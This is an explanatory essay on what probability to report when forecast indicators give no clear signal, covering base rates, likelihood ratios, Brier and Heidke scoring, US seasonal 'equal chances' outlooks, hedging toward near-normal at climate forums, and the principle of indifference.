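# What probability to report when forecast indicators give no clear signal

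## What does it mean for a forecaster to have no signal?

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 100 percent, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow or a 10 percent chance that a bill passes this year. Forecasters usually base this number on a base rate and a set of indicators. The base rate, which climate forecasters call climatology, is how often the event happens in comparable cases. Indicators are measurements or model outputs that forecasters use to move the probability away from the base rate, such as barometer readings, opinion polls or computer simulations of the atmosphere. Sometimes the indicators give no clear reason to move the probability up or down, but someone still wants a forecast.

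Suppose a town council asks a forecaster every autumn how likely the river is to flood that winter. The river has flooded in 20 of the past 100 winters. She watches one indicator, the temperature of a distant part of the ocean, and this autumn it is at its long-term average. She could say 50 percent because she has no reason to favour either outcome, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. She could say 20 percent, the historical rate, as she would have done without the indicator. Or she could say 25 percent because something about the year bothers her. These answers differ enough to change how much the council spends on sandbags.

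Even the 20 percent depends on whether the forecaster counts all 100 winters as comparable or only those since engineers dammed the tributary upstream. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability comes from a prediction method, in which a person selects some features of the situation and applies a rule that turns them into a number. One of his examples is the 87 percent risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie, presumably the frequency among women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped their patients differently might have given a different figure. They could also have started from the rate for all women and treated the mutation as an indicator for adjusting it. Either approach works as long as the doctors don't count the mutation twice.

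### Scoring ten forecasts

A single flood or dry winter is very little evidence of whether 20 percent was a good forecast, so forecasts have to be judged as a set. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent probability, about 30 percent of them happen. Höltgen uses a wider definition, under which a set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur.

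The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 60 percent chance of rain scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry.

The table shows four ways of forecasting rain for the same ten invented days. It rains on one of the first five days and three of the last five, so the base rate is 40 percent.

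| Forecasting habit | Days 1–5 (rain on 1) | Days 6–10 (rain on 3) | Sum of probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sky well | 20% | 60% | 4 | 0.20 |
| Base rate every day | 40% | 40% | 4 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent every day | 50% | 50% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Reads the sky backwards | 60% | 20% | 4 | 0.36 |

The backwards forecaster is calibrated under Höltgen's definition applied to all ten days together, because the probabilities add up to four and it rained four times. The same forecasts fail the narrower test, which checks each stated probability separately, because it rained on only one of the five days given 60 percent. Forecasting the base rate every day passes both tests, even though it doesn't distinguish one day from another. Saying 50 percent every day fails both, though in practice ten days would be far too few to prove that those forecasts are miscalibrated.

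Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score because forecasters had learned to choose whatever statement would earn marks under the older verification systems. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, applied it to ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. His version adds the squared error for "no rain" to the squared error for "rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. The real forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart, and so repeats one number, does best with 30 percent, which scores 0.42. Repeating 50 percent would have scored 0.50, and declaring "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60. Since nobody knows the frequency of rain in advance, Brier advised forecasters without skill to use the climatological probabilities.

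Forecasters have good reason to follow that advice because the score rewards honesty. Statisticians call such a score proper. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a strictly proper scoring rule always gives forecasters an incentive to state their best estimate. It doesn't determine what that estimate should be, so the forecaster on the river also needs a rule for turning a reading into a probability.

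### A likelihood ratio of one

Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

and the likelihood ratio of a reading is the probability of seeing it when the event is on its way, divided by the probability of seeing it when the event is not.

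Medicine uses the same arithmetic for diagnostic tests. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, use the example of an eye patient in southern India, where about 2.5 percent of people over 40 have the most common form of glaucoma. A laser scan flags roughly 60 percent of diseased eyes and 3 percent of healthy ones, so a positive scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.03 = 20. They multiply the starting odds by 20 and get a probability of 37.5 percent. They round the odds from 0.026 to 0.03 before multiplying; without that rounding, the answer is 34 percent. They interpret a ratio of 1 as no change in the likelihood of disease.

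In the river example, if an average ocean temperature is equally common before flood winters and winters without floods, its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds of a flood stay at 1 to 4, and the probability stays at 20 percent. To get to 50 percent, the forecaster would need a ratio of 4, which means that average temperatures are four times as common before floods as before other winters. If the council then asked about something that happens in 80 percent of winters, the same reading would need a ratio of one quarter to bring the probability down to 50 percent. A forecaster who reports 50 percent whenever a reading is uninformative therefore treats that reading as evidence for rare events and against common ones.

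People sometimes answer 50 percent when the evidence tells them nothing, even if they know the base rate. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe an experiment in which participants judged how likely it was that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. When participants knew nothing else, they correctly answered 70 and 30 percent, respectively. Then they read a sketch of "Dick", aged 30, married, able and well liked, which the researchers had written to carry no information about his job. Both groups now answered 50 percent, although the sketch gave them no reason to change their answers.

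The result depends partly on how the problem is presented. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the problem with 97 students in Constance. When the experimenters only said that they had picked the sketches at random, the average answers for Dick were 60.0 percent with a base rate of 30 and 61.2 percent with a base rate of 70. When the students drew the sheet from an urn themselves, the averages were 55.6 and 73.4. Drawing the sheet themselves made students' answers reflect the base rate more, though the low group's average was still 27 points above its answer when it had no sketch. Gigerenzer and his colleagues also rightly argue that a base rate is relevant only if the case really came from the population that the rate describes. Similarly, a hundred winters of river records may not provide a relevant base rate if the climate or the riverbed has changed.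 That possibility is a reason to look for a better base rate, but it isn't a reason to favor 50 percent.

### Four situations under one name

"No signal" can mean that no indicator exists, either because nobody has found a measurement that bears on the question or because nobody took it this year. The forecast then stays at the base rate, unless the reading is missing for a reason connected with the outcome. If an ocean buoy stopped reporting because a storm wrecked it, the missing reading is evidence of a storm. Medical statisticians often face the same problem. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) distinguish missing results from uninterpretable ones, where somebody performed the test but got nothing usable, and warn that the cause of the failure can itself be informative. In the review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests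 Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, for example, pain or swelling prevented a proper examination of some ankles, and the reviewers counted those ankles as injured because they thought a clinician would do the same.

Indicators can also conflict. Likelihood ratios multiply, so if the ocean temperature triples the odds of a flood and a dry-soil survey divides them by three, the product is 1 and the forecaster is back at the base rate of 20 percent, not at 50. Conflicting indicators seldom cancel exactly. If the survey only halves the odds, the product is 1.5 and the probability is 27 percent. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the indicators err independently of each other given the outcome, and Stahlmann and colleagues note that this does not always hold for pairs of medical tests. Two ocean indices computed from the same buoys carry nearly the same information, so a forecaster who multiplies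 both ratios counts the same evidence twice. Tversky and Kahneman observed that redundant inputs tend to raise people's confidence while lowering the accuracy available from a given number of inputs. A forecaster who counts three warm indices against one dry survey may have only one independent piece of evidence on each side.

An indicator can also give a clear reading but have no proven skill. Suppose the ocean is very warm this year and some theory links a warm ocean to wet weather, but the record covers only eight winters. The likelihood ratio is then unknown, which is a weaker claim than that it equals 1. Parikh and colleagues list wide confidence intervals around likelihood ratios among the method's limitations, even in medicine, where there are more cases to study. If years of records showed that floods follow warm and cold autumns equally often, Tversky and Kahneman's principle would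 apply, which is to make the same prediction in every case when predictability is nil. With eight winters, the base rate is a provisional answer, and a forecaster who trusts the physics may have grounds for moving a little way from it.

The river forecaster is in the last of the four situations, with a working indicator at its neutral value. This situation is the most likely to mislead, because "neutral" describes a position on the indicator's scale. Whether a neutral reading changes the probability depends on what has followed such readings in the past. For example, an indicator might read high in 25 percent of seasons, neutral in 50 percent and low in 25 percent, and the event might follow 60 percent of the high readings, 30 percent of the neutral ones and 50 percent of the low ones. Over 200 seasons, the counts would look like this.

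| Reading | Seasons | Event | No event | Event frequency | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 2.03 |
| Neutral | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0.58 |
| Low | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 1.35 |
| All | 200 | 85 | 115 | 42.5% | |

The base rate is 42.5 percent, but the right forecast after a neutral reading is 30 percent. A neutral reading preceded 30 of the 85 events (35 percent) and 70 of the 115 seasons without one (61 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.58. The base rate is a weighted average of the event frequencies after the three readings, so if the frequencies after both extreme readings are above it, the frequency after a neutral reading must be below it. The neutral frequency equals the base rate only when the weighted departures at the two extremes cancel out.

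Medicine has a word for this distinction that forecasting lacks. Stahlmann and colleagues call a result "intermediate" when it falls between clearly positive and clearly negative, and reserve "indeterminate" for intermediate results whose likelihood ratio is 1. The glaucoma scan shows how much the two can differ. Its score runs from 0 to 100, and the patient whose odds Parikh and colleagues multiplied by 20 had scored 48. That 20 is the likelihood ratio for a positive test, meaning any score past the cutoff. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains that the ratio for one exact value is a different quantity. The ratio for a score of exactly 48 is therefore probably below 20, but the score still gives a good deal of information about the patient, even though it is near the middle of the scale.

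Forecasters can estimate how likely an event is after a neutral reading only if someone has recorded past neutral cases. Many diagnostic studies discard inconclusive results, and Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this can make a test look more accurate than it is. A forecaster who records only warm and cold autumns makes the same mistake and has no record to consult when an autumn is average.

### Leaning from where?

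Forecasters say they lean towards an outcome when they give it a higher probability than some reference forecast does. The reference can be equal chances, which gives every listed outcome the same probability, or the base rate, and people rarely say which they mean. If the river forecaster tells the council there is a 30 percent chance of a flood, she leans ten points towards a flood relative to the base rate and twenty points against one relative to equal chances. In the table above, a low reading leads to a forecast of exactly 50 percent, which is no lean relative to equal chances but a lean of 7.5 points towards the event relative to the base rate.

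Even texts that teach the arithmetic can mix up the two references. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* correctly gives 1 as the likelihood ratio of an uninformative test, but then explains a ratio above 1 as a probability better than heads or tails. For the glaucoma patient, who starts at 2.5 percent, a ratio of 2 gives only about 5 percent. Parikh and colleagues raise that patient's probability some fifteenfold, to 38 percent, and remark that this is worse than the toss of a coin. That is a reasonable comment on whether to start treatment, but the scan's contribution should be measured against the patient's starting 2.5 percent, not against a coin toss.

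Brier used the base rate as his reference. In his ten forecasts, repeating the long-run climatological figure of 20 percent every time would have scored 0.44, and repeating 30 percent would have scored 0.42, where lower is better. He counted the difference as credit for recognising that the period was wetter than normal, even though neither forecast distinguished one occasion from the next. On seasonal climate maps, "equal chances" can mean both the base rate and an even split, because climate forecasters usually draw their categories to have equal base rates. The river's outcomes are not equally likely, so if a councillor tells the forecaster not to lean either way without a signal, he could mean the base rate of 20 percent or an even 50, and she can't know which until he names the reference.

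## How do seasonal climate forecasters handle a missing signal?

Every month, the US Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, maps expected temperature and precipitation across the country for the next 13 overlapping three-month seasons. To define the categories for each place, its forecasters sort past seasons from a 30-year base period into three groups of ten. For temperature, the coldest ten are "below normal", the warmest ten "above normal" and the ten in between "near normal", so each category has a base rate of one third. According to the Center's *How to Read the 3-class Three-Month Outlook maps*, the forecasters give all three categories 33.33 percent where none of their tools favours above or below normal. They label such an area "EC", for equal chances.

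When forecasters at the Climate Prediction Center have no signal, they report the base rate of each category. Huug van den Dool (2012), in *Notes About CPC Seasonal Prediction*, lists the labels they have used for this: I for indeterminate, CP and CL for climatological probabilities, and now EC for equal chances. CL was still in use in the Center's *Skill Score Explanation* (2003). CP and CL describe the rule itself, while EC is accurate only because the categories now have equal base rates. Before December 1994 the base rates were 30, 40 and 30 percent, so a forecaster without a signal reported those numbers.

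### One number on the map

Van den Dool explains that, by an unwritten rule, every forecast should fit on a single map, so forecasters print one probability for each place and readers work out the other two. If above normal has a 40 percent chance, near normal stays at 33.3 percent and below normal gets the remaining 26.7 percent. This is a good approximation when the odds shift only slightly. For example, if seasonal temperatures follow a bell curve and a forecaster expects the season to be 0.18 standard deviations warmer than normal, above normal should get 40 percent and near normal should lose only half a percentage point.

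When one extreme is strongly favoured, the usual rule would leave the opposite extreme with no probability. So once the favoured category reaches 70 percent, the forecasters fix the opposite one at 3.3 percent and give the rest to the middle. If near normal is favoured, at 40 percent for example, the two extremes get 30 percent each. The Weather Service doesn't allow both extremes to gain at the expense of the middle, so a forecaster who expects a winter to be either very wet or very dry can't show that on the map.

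Van den Dool also says that forecasters mark a whole area EC if the favoured category does not reach 40 percent anywhere in it. A region with a 38 percent chance of warmth throughout is therefore mapped at 33.3 percent, but a place with the same chance keeps its colour if a neighbouring district reaches 40 percent. An area marked EC could have a lean of up to six points that the map does not show.

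It's unclear whether forecasters still follow this rule. The Center's guide to reading the maps doesn't mention it and requires only that the favoured category exceed 33.33 percent. The map key's colour for low probabilities, which Western Water Assessment's *Seasonal Temperature Outlook* gives as 33.3 to 39.9 percent, doesn't settle the question, because the old rule also required such a colour for the edges of a region with a stronger centre. In the Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2025), the forecaster Johnna Infanti describes large areas of Alaska with a 33 to 40 percent chance of above-normal precipitation. This suggests that the threshold no longer applied, though a small patch at 40 percent within each area would satisfy it. The rule is best treated as the practice in 2012, and it may have lapsed since.

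Even without the threshold, EC covers several situations. *Understanding NOAA's monthly and seasonal climate outlooks*, an explainer on the US government's Climate.gov site, lists a lack of strong influences and a conflict between them. Mason (2011), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, adds a lack of forecasting skill for that place and season. He distinguishes these situations from areas where forecasters make no statement, because giving climatological probabilities makes a claim that could be wrong, namely that each outcome is as likely as it was in the base period.

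### When a third is no longer a third

*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) examined the outlooks that the Center issued each month from December 1994 to December 1998. Each month's set had 14 temperature maps and 14 precipitation maps, covering 102 areas of the contiguous United States, with lead times from half a month to more than a year. Wilks sorted the forecasts into 15 bins by stated probability and plotted how often the outcome followed in each bin. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, perfectly calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal.

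Wilks then fitted a straight line to the points. If the line lies above the diagonal, the event happened more often than the forecasters expected. A slope of 1 means that their leans were the right size, so the event happened ten percentage points more often in places given 40 percent than in places given 30 percent. A steeper slope means that they leaned too little, a shallower one that they leaned too much, and a slope of zero or below that their leans were worthless.

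The forecasts were far too cold. In outlooks issued half a month before the season began, the forecasters gave above-normal temperatures an average probability of 35 percent, but these occurred about 49 percent of the time. They gave below-normal temperatures an average of 32 percent, and these occurred about 25 percent of the time. The outlooks were also too dry. The forecasters used 1961–90 as their base period, and 1995–98 was warmer and wetter. A small warming can produce an error this large, because on a bell curve, raising the average by 0.4 standard deviations increases the chance of above-normal temperatures from 33 to 49 percent.

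Wilks compares the user of such forecasts to a gambler who believes that both of his dice are fair, when one of them has two sixes and no three. The dice average 7.5 per throw instead of 7, so the gambler's sums are correct and his bets are still bad. The same thing happened to forecasters who said EC. Wilks gives a formula for correcting the forecasts after the fact:

corrected = a × (stated − average stated) + average outcome,

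where a stretches or shrinks the leans. For warm seasons at the shortest lead, a is 2.1, and for cool ones it is 1.2. Applied to an equal-chances forecast, the formula gives roughly 26 percent for below normal, 29 for near normal and 45 for above normal. Because Wilks fitted the correction to the same four years that he was correcting, it looks better than it would on new data, and he did not expect it to hold for later outlooks. But it does show how far from neutral an EC label had become. Relative to what was actually happening, giving each category a third was a lean of about 12 points against warmth.

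### A neutral Pacific

The forecasters' main indicator is the surface temperature of the tropical Pacific. It swings between a warm state, El Niño, and a cold state, La Niña, in a cycle called ENSO that shifts weather patterns over North America. Wilks split the outlooks by the temperature of one stretch of the eastern Pacific, counting anything within 0.4°C of average as near normal. The table gives his results for warm seasons at the half-month lead. The observed frequencies are calculated from the averages and biases he reports, and the spread is the standard deviation of the stated probabilities.

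| Pacific during the season | Average forecast of a warm season | Warm seasons observed | Spread of forecasts | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 34% | 62% | 4.1 points | 0.97 |
| Near normal | 35% | 39% | 3.5 points | 3.11 |
| Warm | 35% | 48% | 7.6 points | 1.81 |

When the Pacific was near normal, the forecasters stayed closest to one third, as expected with their best indicator neutral. Their departures from one third were still very informative. On the fitted line, a stated 30 percent corresponds to warm seasons 23 percent of the time, and a stated 40 percent to 54 percent. A stated third corresponds to 34 percent, so in these seasons the equal-chances forecasts were about right, but the departures from them were about a third of the size they should have been. Wilks found slopes of 2.99 and 3.17 at longer leads and concluded that sharper temperature forecasts would have been justified.

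Forecasters were probably this well informed when their main indicator was neutral because they had others. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of CPC's Operational 0.5-Month Lead Seasonal Outlooks*, identify ENSO and long-term trends as the two dominant sources of skill in the Center's outlooks, and the trend remains when the Pacific is neutral. This would also explain why precipitation forecasts, which depend much less on trends, are not similarly underconfident. For precipitation at leads of up to two and a half months with a neutral Pacific, Wilks found slopes close to the ideal of 1: 1.04 for dry seasons and 0.82 for wet ones.

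Two problems limit what we can conclude from the slope of 3, however. First, the thousands of area forecasts amount to a much smaller number of independent tests, because four years contain few separate spells of neutral Pacific, the seasons overlap, and a typical map has three or fewer distinct features. Second, Wilks classified each forecast by the state of the Pacific during the season being forecast. Someone forecasting a year ahead did not know that the Pacific would be neutral, so they can't have been cautious for that reason.

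Peng and colleagues reached a milder verdict after examining 15 years of outlooks. They found that forecasters had considerably underestimated the warming trend and were slightly overconfident about precipitation, but that stated probabilities otherwise matched observed frequencies fairly well. They think the usual weak leans are justified, though disappointing to some users, because seasonal signals are small relative to the noise. I would give their 15-year study more weight when judging the typical lean. Forecasters could still have been too timid in neutral seasons, because overconfidence in other seasons can offset that timidity when the results are pooled.

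The warming error persisted. A reliability diagram for 1995–2014 in *Seasonal Verification Part 3*, a post on Climate.gov, shows that when forecasters gave a 37 percent chance of above-normal temperatures, such temperatures occurred almost half the time. The forecasters also predicted below-normal temperatures too often. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), at Columbia University, made the same mistake, even though it moved its base period forward twice between 1997 and 2008. Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010) found in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* that its outlooks for those years gave above-normal temperatures too little probability. Its forecasters had routinely moved the models' probabilities towards climatology, which is a sensible precaution against overconfidence but also moves a forecast towards an outdated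 base rate.

The Climate Prediction Center has since changed its practice. In May 2021 it moved to a 1991–2020 base period, and its forecasters now also consult a trend tool that compares the latest 15 years with that period. When Infanti wrote her discussion in August 2025, the Pacific was neutral, at 0.3°C below average. The outlook for that autumn still favoured warmth over most of the country, with probabilities of 60 to 70 percent in parts of the Southwest and Northeast, because of trends, dry soils and agreement among the models. It labelled the Northern Plains EC. The models' forecasts had become less certain there, possibly because of cold air from the north and the chance of a La Niña.

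### Losing to "always warm"

The Center grades its outlooks with the Heidke skill score, which counts how often the favoured category occurs:

score = 100 × (H − E) / (T − E).

T is the number of forecasts, H the number of hits and E the number of hits expected from guessing, which is T/3 with three categories. A forecaster with 45 hits in 90 forecasts scores 100 × (45 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 25. A perfect record scores 100, and one with no hits scores −50.

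An equal-chances (EC) forecast favours no category, so the scorers count it as one third of a hit. That equals the number of hits expected by chance, so the score is zero whatever the weather does. Each EC area pulls the whole map's score toward zero, as the Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* (2026) show for May–July 2026.

| May–July 2026 | Score outside EC areas | Share of map outside EC areas | Score for whole map |
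|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 50.00 | 86.64% | 43.32 |
| Precipitation | 17.19 | 41.38% | 7.11 |

The last column is the product of the other two. A score of 50 means the favoured category occurred in two thirds of the area where forecasters named one, and a score of 17.19 means it occurred in about 45 percent. Outlooks with two categories work the same way. Harnos and colleagues, in the National Weather Service's *Climate Prediction S&T Digest* (2017), count EC areas as half hits and half misses when they grade forecasts for three to four weeks ahead.

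The two ways of scoring give forecasters opposite incentives. If their managers look only at the score outside EC areas, forecasters can raise it by marking every doubtful area EC. If the managers look at the whole map, forecasters never gain by marking an area EC, because any category with a better than one-in-three chance has a positive expected score. Mason advises including climatological forecasts when comparing two forecasting systems, since a system should get credit for useful departures from the base rate. He sees a case for leaving them out when the only question is whether to believe the departures.

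In *Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts*, Baxter (2016), who worked at the Center, compared its half-month-lead temperature outlooks from 1995 to 2016 with a forecast of "above normal" for every place and season. Over the whole map, the official outlooks scored an average of 13.01 and the always-warm forecast 21.33. In the areas outside EC, where the forecasters had favoured one category, the official outlooks averaged 24.36. The Center's official performance measure at the time used only those areas.

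The always-warm forecast was right about 48 percent of the time, and the official forecasters were right about 50 percent of the time where they favored a category. This doesn't prove that they beat the always-warm forecast in those places, because they may have favored a category mainly where warming made the answer easy. But much of their deficit over the whole map came from the areas they left at equal chances (EC), which added nothing to their score while temperatures kept landing in the warm third. Baxter found that the official outlooks did better than the always-warm forecast in parts of the Northwest and the far south, probably because of ENSO, and that they beat it only in periods when the weather turned out cold.

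The comparison is harsh on the official forecasters because the Heidke score ignores probabilities and treats a 40 percent chance of warmth as a flat prediction. "100 percent warm everywhere" would be a terrible probability forecast, since it fails more than half the time, and Baxter limits his conclusion to forecasts without probabilities. Mason also points out that a trend can make forecasts look skilful even if they don't distinguish one year from the next. An always-warm forecast has this kind of skill. Mason suggests scoring the trend and the year-to-year variations separately.

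Neither objection justifies the EC label, because a forecaster who knows that the warm third occurs 48 percent of the time should not give it a 33 percent chance. Baxter proposed dropping EC from the temperature outlooks and exploring forecasts relative to a current climatology. If forecasters keep the old categories, they should state a lean towards warmth even when they know nothing about the particular season. Redrawing the categories around the present climate would return each one's base rate to a third, which would make EC accurate. The two maps would represent the same belief about the coming temperatures, although only the first would show a lean towards warmth.

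### Near normal as the safe choice

A forecaster without a signal may also be tempted to pick the middle category because it sounds modest. This temptation matters most at regional climate outlook forums, where meteorologists from neighbouring countries meet before a season to agree on a joint forecast. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and its partners pioneered these meetings in Africa in the late 1990s, according to WMO's *Regional Climate Outlook Forums*. Forum forecasts usually have the same three categories as the American maps.

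Favouring near normal is a bold forecast. A forecaster can give the warm third 40 percent if she expects a slightly warmer season, but to give the middle third 40 percent she has to think both extremes are less likely than usual. If her forecast is a bell curve centred on normal, its variance must be about a third smaller than usual, which requires a correlation of about 0.57 between her forecasts and the outcomes. Van den Dool says that adding seven points to the near-normal category takes "very high skill", which the Center doesn't have. Wilks found that the Center's few forecasts favouring near normal in 1995–98 had poor reliability and resolution. The IRI capped its probability for the category at 40 percent after checking past forecasts.

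Some forums nevertheless use a scoring rule that rewards near-normal forecasts. As Mason describes it, forecasters who favour near normal get half a hit when an extreme occurs, provided they gave that extreme a higher probability than the other. Suppose they know nothing and all three outcomes are equally likely. An equal-chances forecast scores a third of a hit on average. A forecast of 25 percent below normal, 40 near and 35 above scores a full hit when the season is near normal, half a hit when it is above and nothing when it is below, which averages half a hit. The forecasters raise their score by 50 percent without learning anything about the season. Brier wanted to get rid of this kind of scoring in 1950.

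Mason also gives an invented ten-year record of rainfall forecasts to show how this kind of hedging performs under better scores. The forecasters favour near normal in five years, but it occurs in only one of those. They give it a probability of 41.5 percent on average, although it occurs in only two of the ten years. The category they favour occurs in four of the ten years, but with half hits their score would be six out of ten. On a score that uses the full probabilities, they do slightly worse than someone who always gives each category a third. A person who bet $100 on their probabilities at fair odds, and reinvested the proceeds each year, would have $53.57 left.

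The invented forecasts still contain some information. Given two years with different outcomes, they correctly identify the wetter one about 68 percent of the time. Mason concludes that users might benefit from such forecasts once someone corrects the probabilities. The record shows how hedging can harm forecasts, but because it is fictional, it doesn't show how often forecasters at real forums hedge.

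African centres have been moving away from forecasts negotiated among experts. The *ACCOF19 Consensus Statement* (2025), from the African Centre of Meteorological Applications for Development (ACMAD), describes an objective procedure that starts from global model output, which the continent's regional centres set up on WMO's recommendation. The East African forum also released an objective outlook in August 2025, according to ICPAC's *Statement from the 71st Greater Horn of Africa Climate Outlook Forum* (2025). But forecasts still use the middle category. ACMAD's *ACCOF 21 Statement* (2026), which forecasters agreed in Lusaka in June, predicts a warmer-than-normal August to October for a belt of countries from Mali to Zimbabwe and "Near-Normal temperatures" for the rest of the continent. That phrase could mean that the models favoured the middle third there, or that they favoured no category,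 in which case an American forecaster would have written EC (equal chances).

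## Does ignorance justify equal probabilities?

Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event by having a person list outcomes about which they are equally undecided, then taking the share of those outcomes in which the event happens. The rule behind this definition is that people who have no evidence favouring one possibility over another should give them all the same probability. John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its current name, the principle of indifference, in 1921. The river forecaster would need this principle to defend an answer of 50 percent. Climate forecasters who print one third for each category don't need it, because they drew the categories to have equal base rates.

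Philosophers disagree about how little a person has to know before the principle applies. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, distinguishes three versions. The weakest covers only people with no evidence at all. The next also covers people whose evidence is symmetric between the possibilities, so that swapping the labels would change nothing. The strongest requires equal probabilities whenever the evidence is compatible with them. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the chance of a wet winter is between 20 and 60 percent, with normal and dry winters making up the rest. Her evidence is not symmetric, because it gives a range only for wet winters, so the first two versions don't apply. The strongest requires her to give each outcome a probability of one third, because 33 percent lies within the range.

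*Indifference to anti-Humean chances* (Gallow 2022) describes a more modest position and names Keynes among its advocates. On this view, people should give equal probabilities to possibilities for which their evidence is symmetric, but having no evidence doesn't by itself make all possibilities symmetric. A forecaster who assigns equal probabilities therefore still has to show that her possibilities are symmetric.

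### As even as the evidence allows

The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended the principle to people who know something, but not enough to fix every probability. His method uses entropy, which measures how evenly a forecast spreads its probability:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Jaynes chooses the forecast with the highest entropy among those that agree with the evidence. If there is no evidence, that forecast gives every outcome the same probability. For three outcomes, equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10 (using natural logarithms), while probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent have an entropy of 0.90.

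Suppose a forecaster has good evidence that the warm third has a 40 percent chance and knows nothing else. Maximum entropy splits the remainder evenly, giving 40, 30 and 30 percent for the warm, middle and cold thirds. Readers of the American seasonal maps interpret the same 40 percent as 40, 33.3 and 26.7. The map convention is better here, because whatever makes warm seasons more likely usually makes cold ones less likely. Maximum entropy treats the categories as unordered labels unless the forecaster adds what she knows about their order as another constraint.

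Williamson's approach also has this structure. A person should first calibrate, keeping only the probabilities that match the chances they have evidence for, and then equivocate, choosing the most even forecast among those that remain. He describes a cancer patient who has a 70 percent chance of carrying a genetic profile whose carriers have an 80 percent chance of survival. She has no figure for non-carriers, so her chance of survival is between 56 percent, if no non-carriers survive, and 86 percent, if they all do. Williamson uses the case to make a different point, but under his method she would equivocate by giving non-carriers an even chance of survival, so she should report 0.56 + (0.3 × 0.5), or 71 percent.

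Suppose instead that her doctor had told her only that her chance was between 56 and 86 percent, without mentioning genes. The most even forecast would then be 56 percent, the end of the range nearest to 50. This is 15 points lower than before, even though the range is the same, because she now divides the possibilities into two (survival or not) instead of four (carrier or not, survival or not).

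### The smallest worst case

The best argument for the most even forecast is that it limits how badly a forecaster can do. With three outcomes, this takes only a little algebra. Suppose she gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and add up the squared errors over all three categories, as Brier did in his original score. If outcome k happens, her loss is

Lₖ = 1 − 2pₖ + S, where S = p₁² + p₂² + p₃².

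For equal chances, S is 1/3, so the loss is 1 − 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 whatever happens.

For any other forecast, take the plain average of the three possible losses. The probabilities add up to 1, so this average is 1/3 + S. We also know that

(p₁ − 1/3)² + (p₂ − 1/3)² + (p₃ − 1/3)² = S − 1/3,

and the left side is positive unless all three probabilities are equal. An unequal forecast therefore has an S above 1/3 and an average loss above 2/3. Its largest loss is at least as big as its average, so it always risks more than 2/3. Equal chances is the only forecast that doesn't.

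This protection greatly reduces expected accuracy when the forecaster knows the base rates. Suppose the three outcomes occur in 60, 30 and 10 percent of comparable cases. The table compares equal chances with the base-rate forecast and with a forecast between the two.

| Forecast | Loss if first happens | Loss if second happens | Loss if third happens | Average at the base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
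| 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | 0.465 | 0.665 | 0.965 | 0.575 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.260 | 0.860 | 1.260 | 0.540 |

The base-rate forecast can have almost twice the loss of equal chances on a single occasion, but that happens only one time in ten. Over many occasions its loss averages 0.54, compared with 0.667 for equal chances. A forecaster who chooses equal chances here accepts an extra average loss of 0.127 per forecast to avoid the larger loss from an outcome whose frequency she already knows.

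Williamson's argument avoids this mistake because he minimises the worst expected loss across only the chances that the evidence leaves open. If the evidence fixes the chances at 60%, 30% and 10%, there is only one case to consider, and the best forecast matches those chances. He uses a logarithmic loss, which he derives from four conditions on what people should expect to lose by doubting something true, but squared error gives the same answer here.

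Even rough knowledge of the base rate can rule out equal chances. Suppose the river forecaster knows only that the long-run chance of a flood is between 10 and 30 percent. Under the modern two-outcome score, a forecast of 50 percent always receives a penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 30 percent has an expected penalty of 0.13 if the true rate is 10 percent and 0.21 if it is 30 percent, so it does better at every rate in that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives the general theorem, which covers any continuous, strictly proper score. If a forecast lies outside the range of mixtures of the possible chances, some forecast inside that range has a better expected score under every possible chance.

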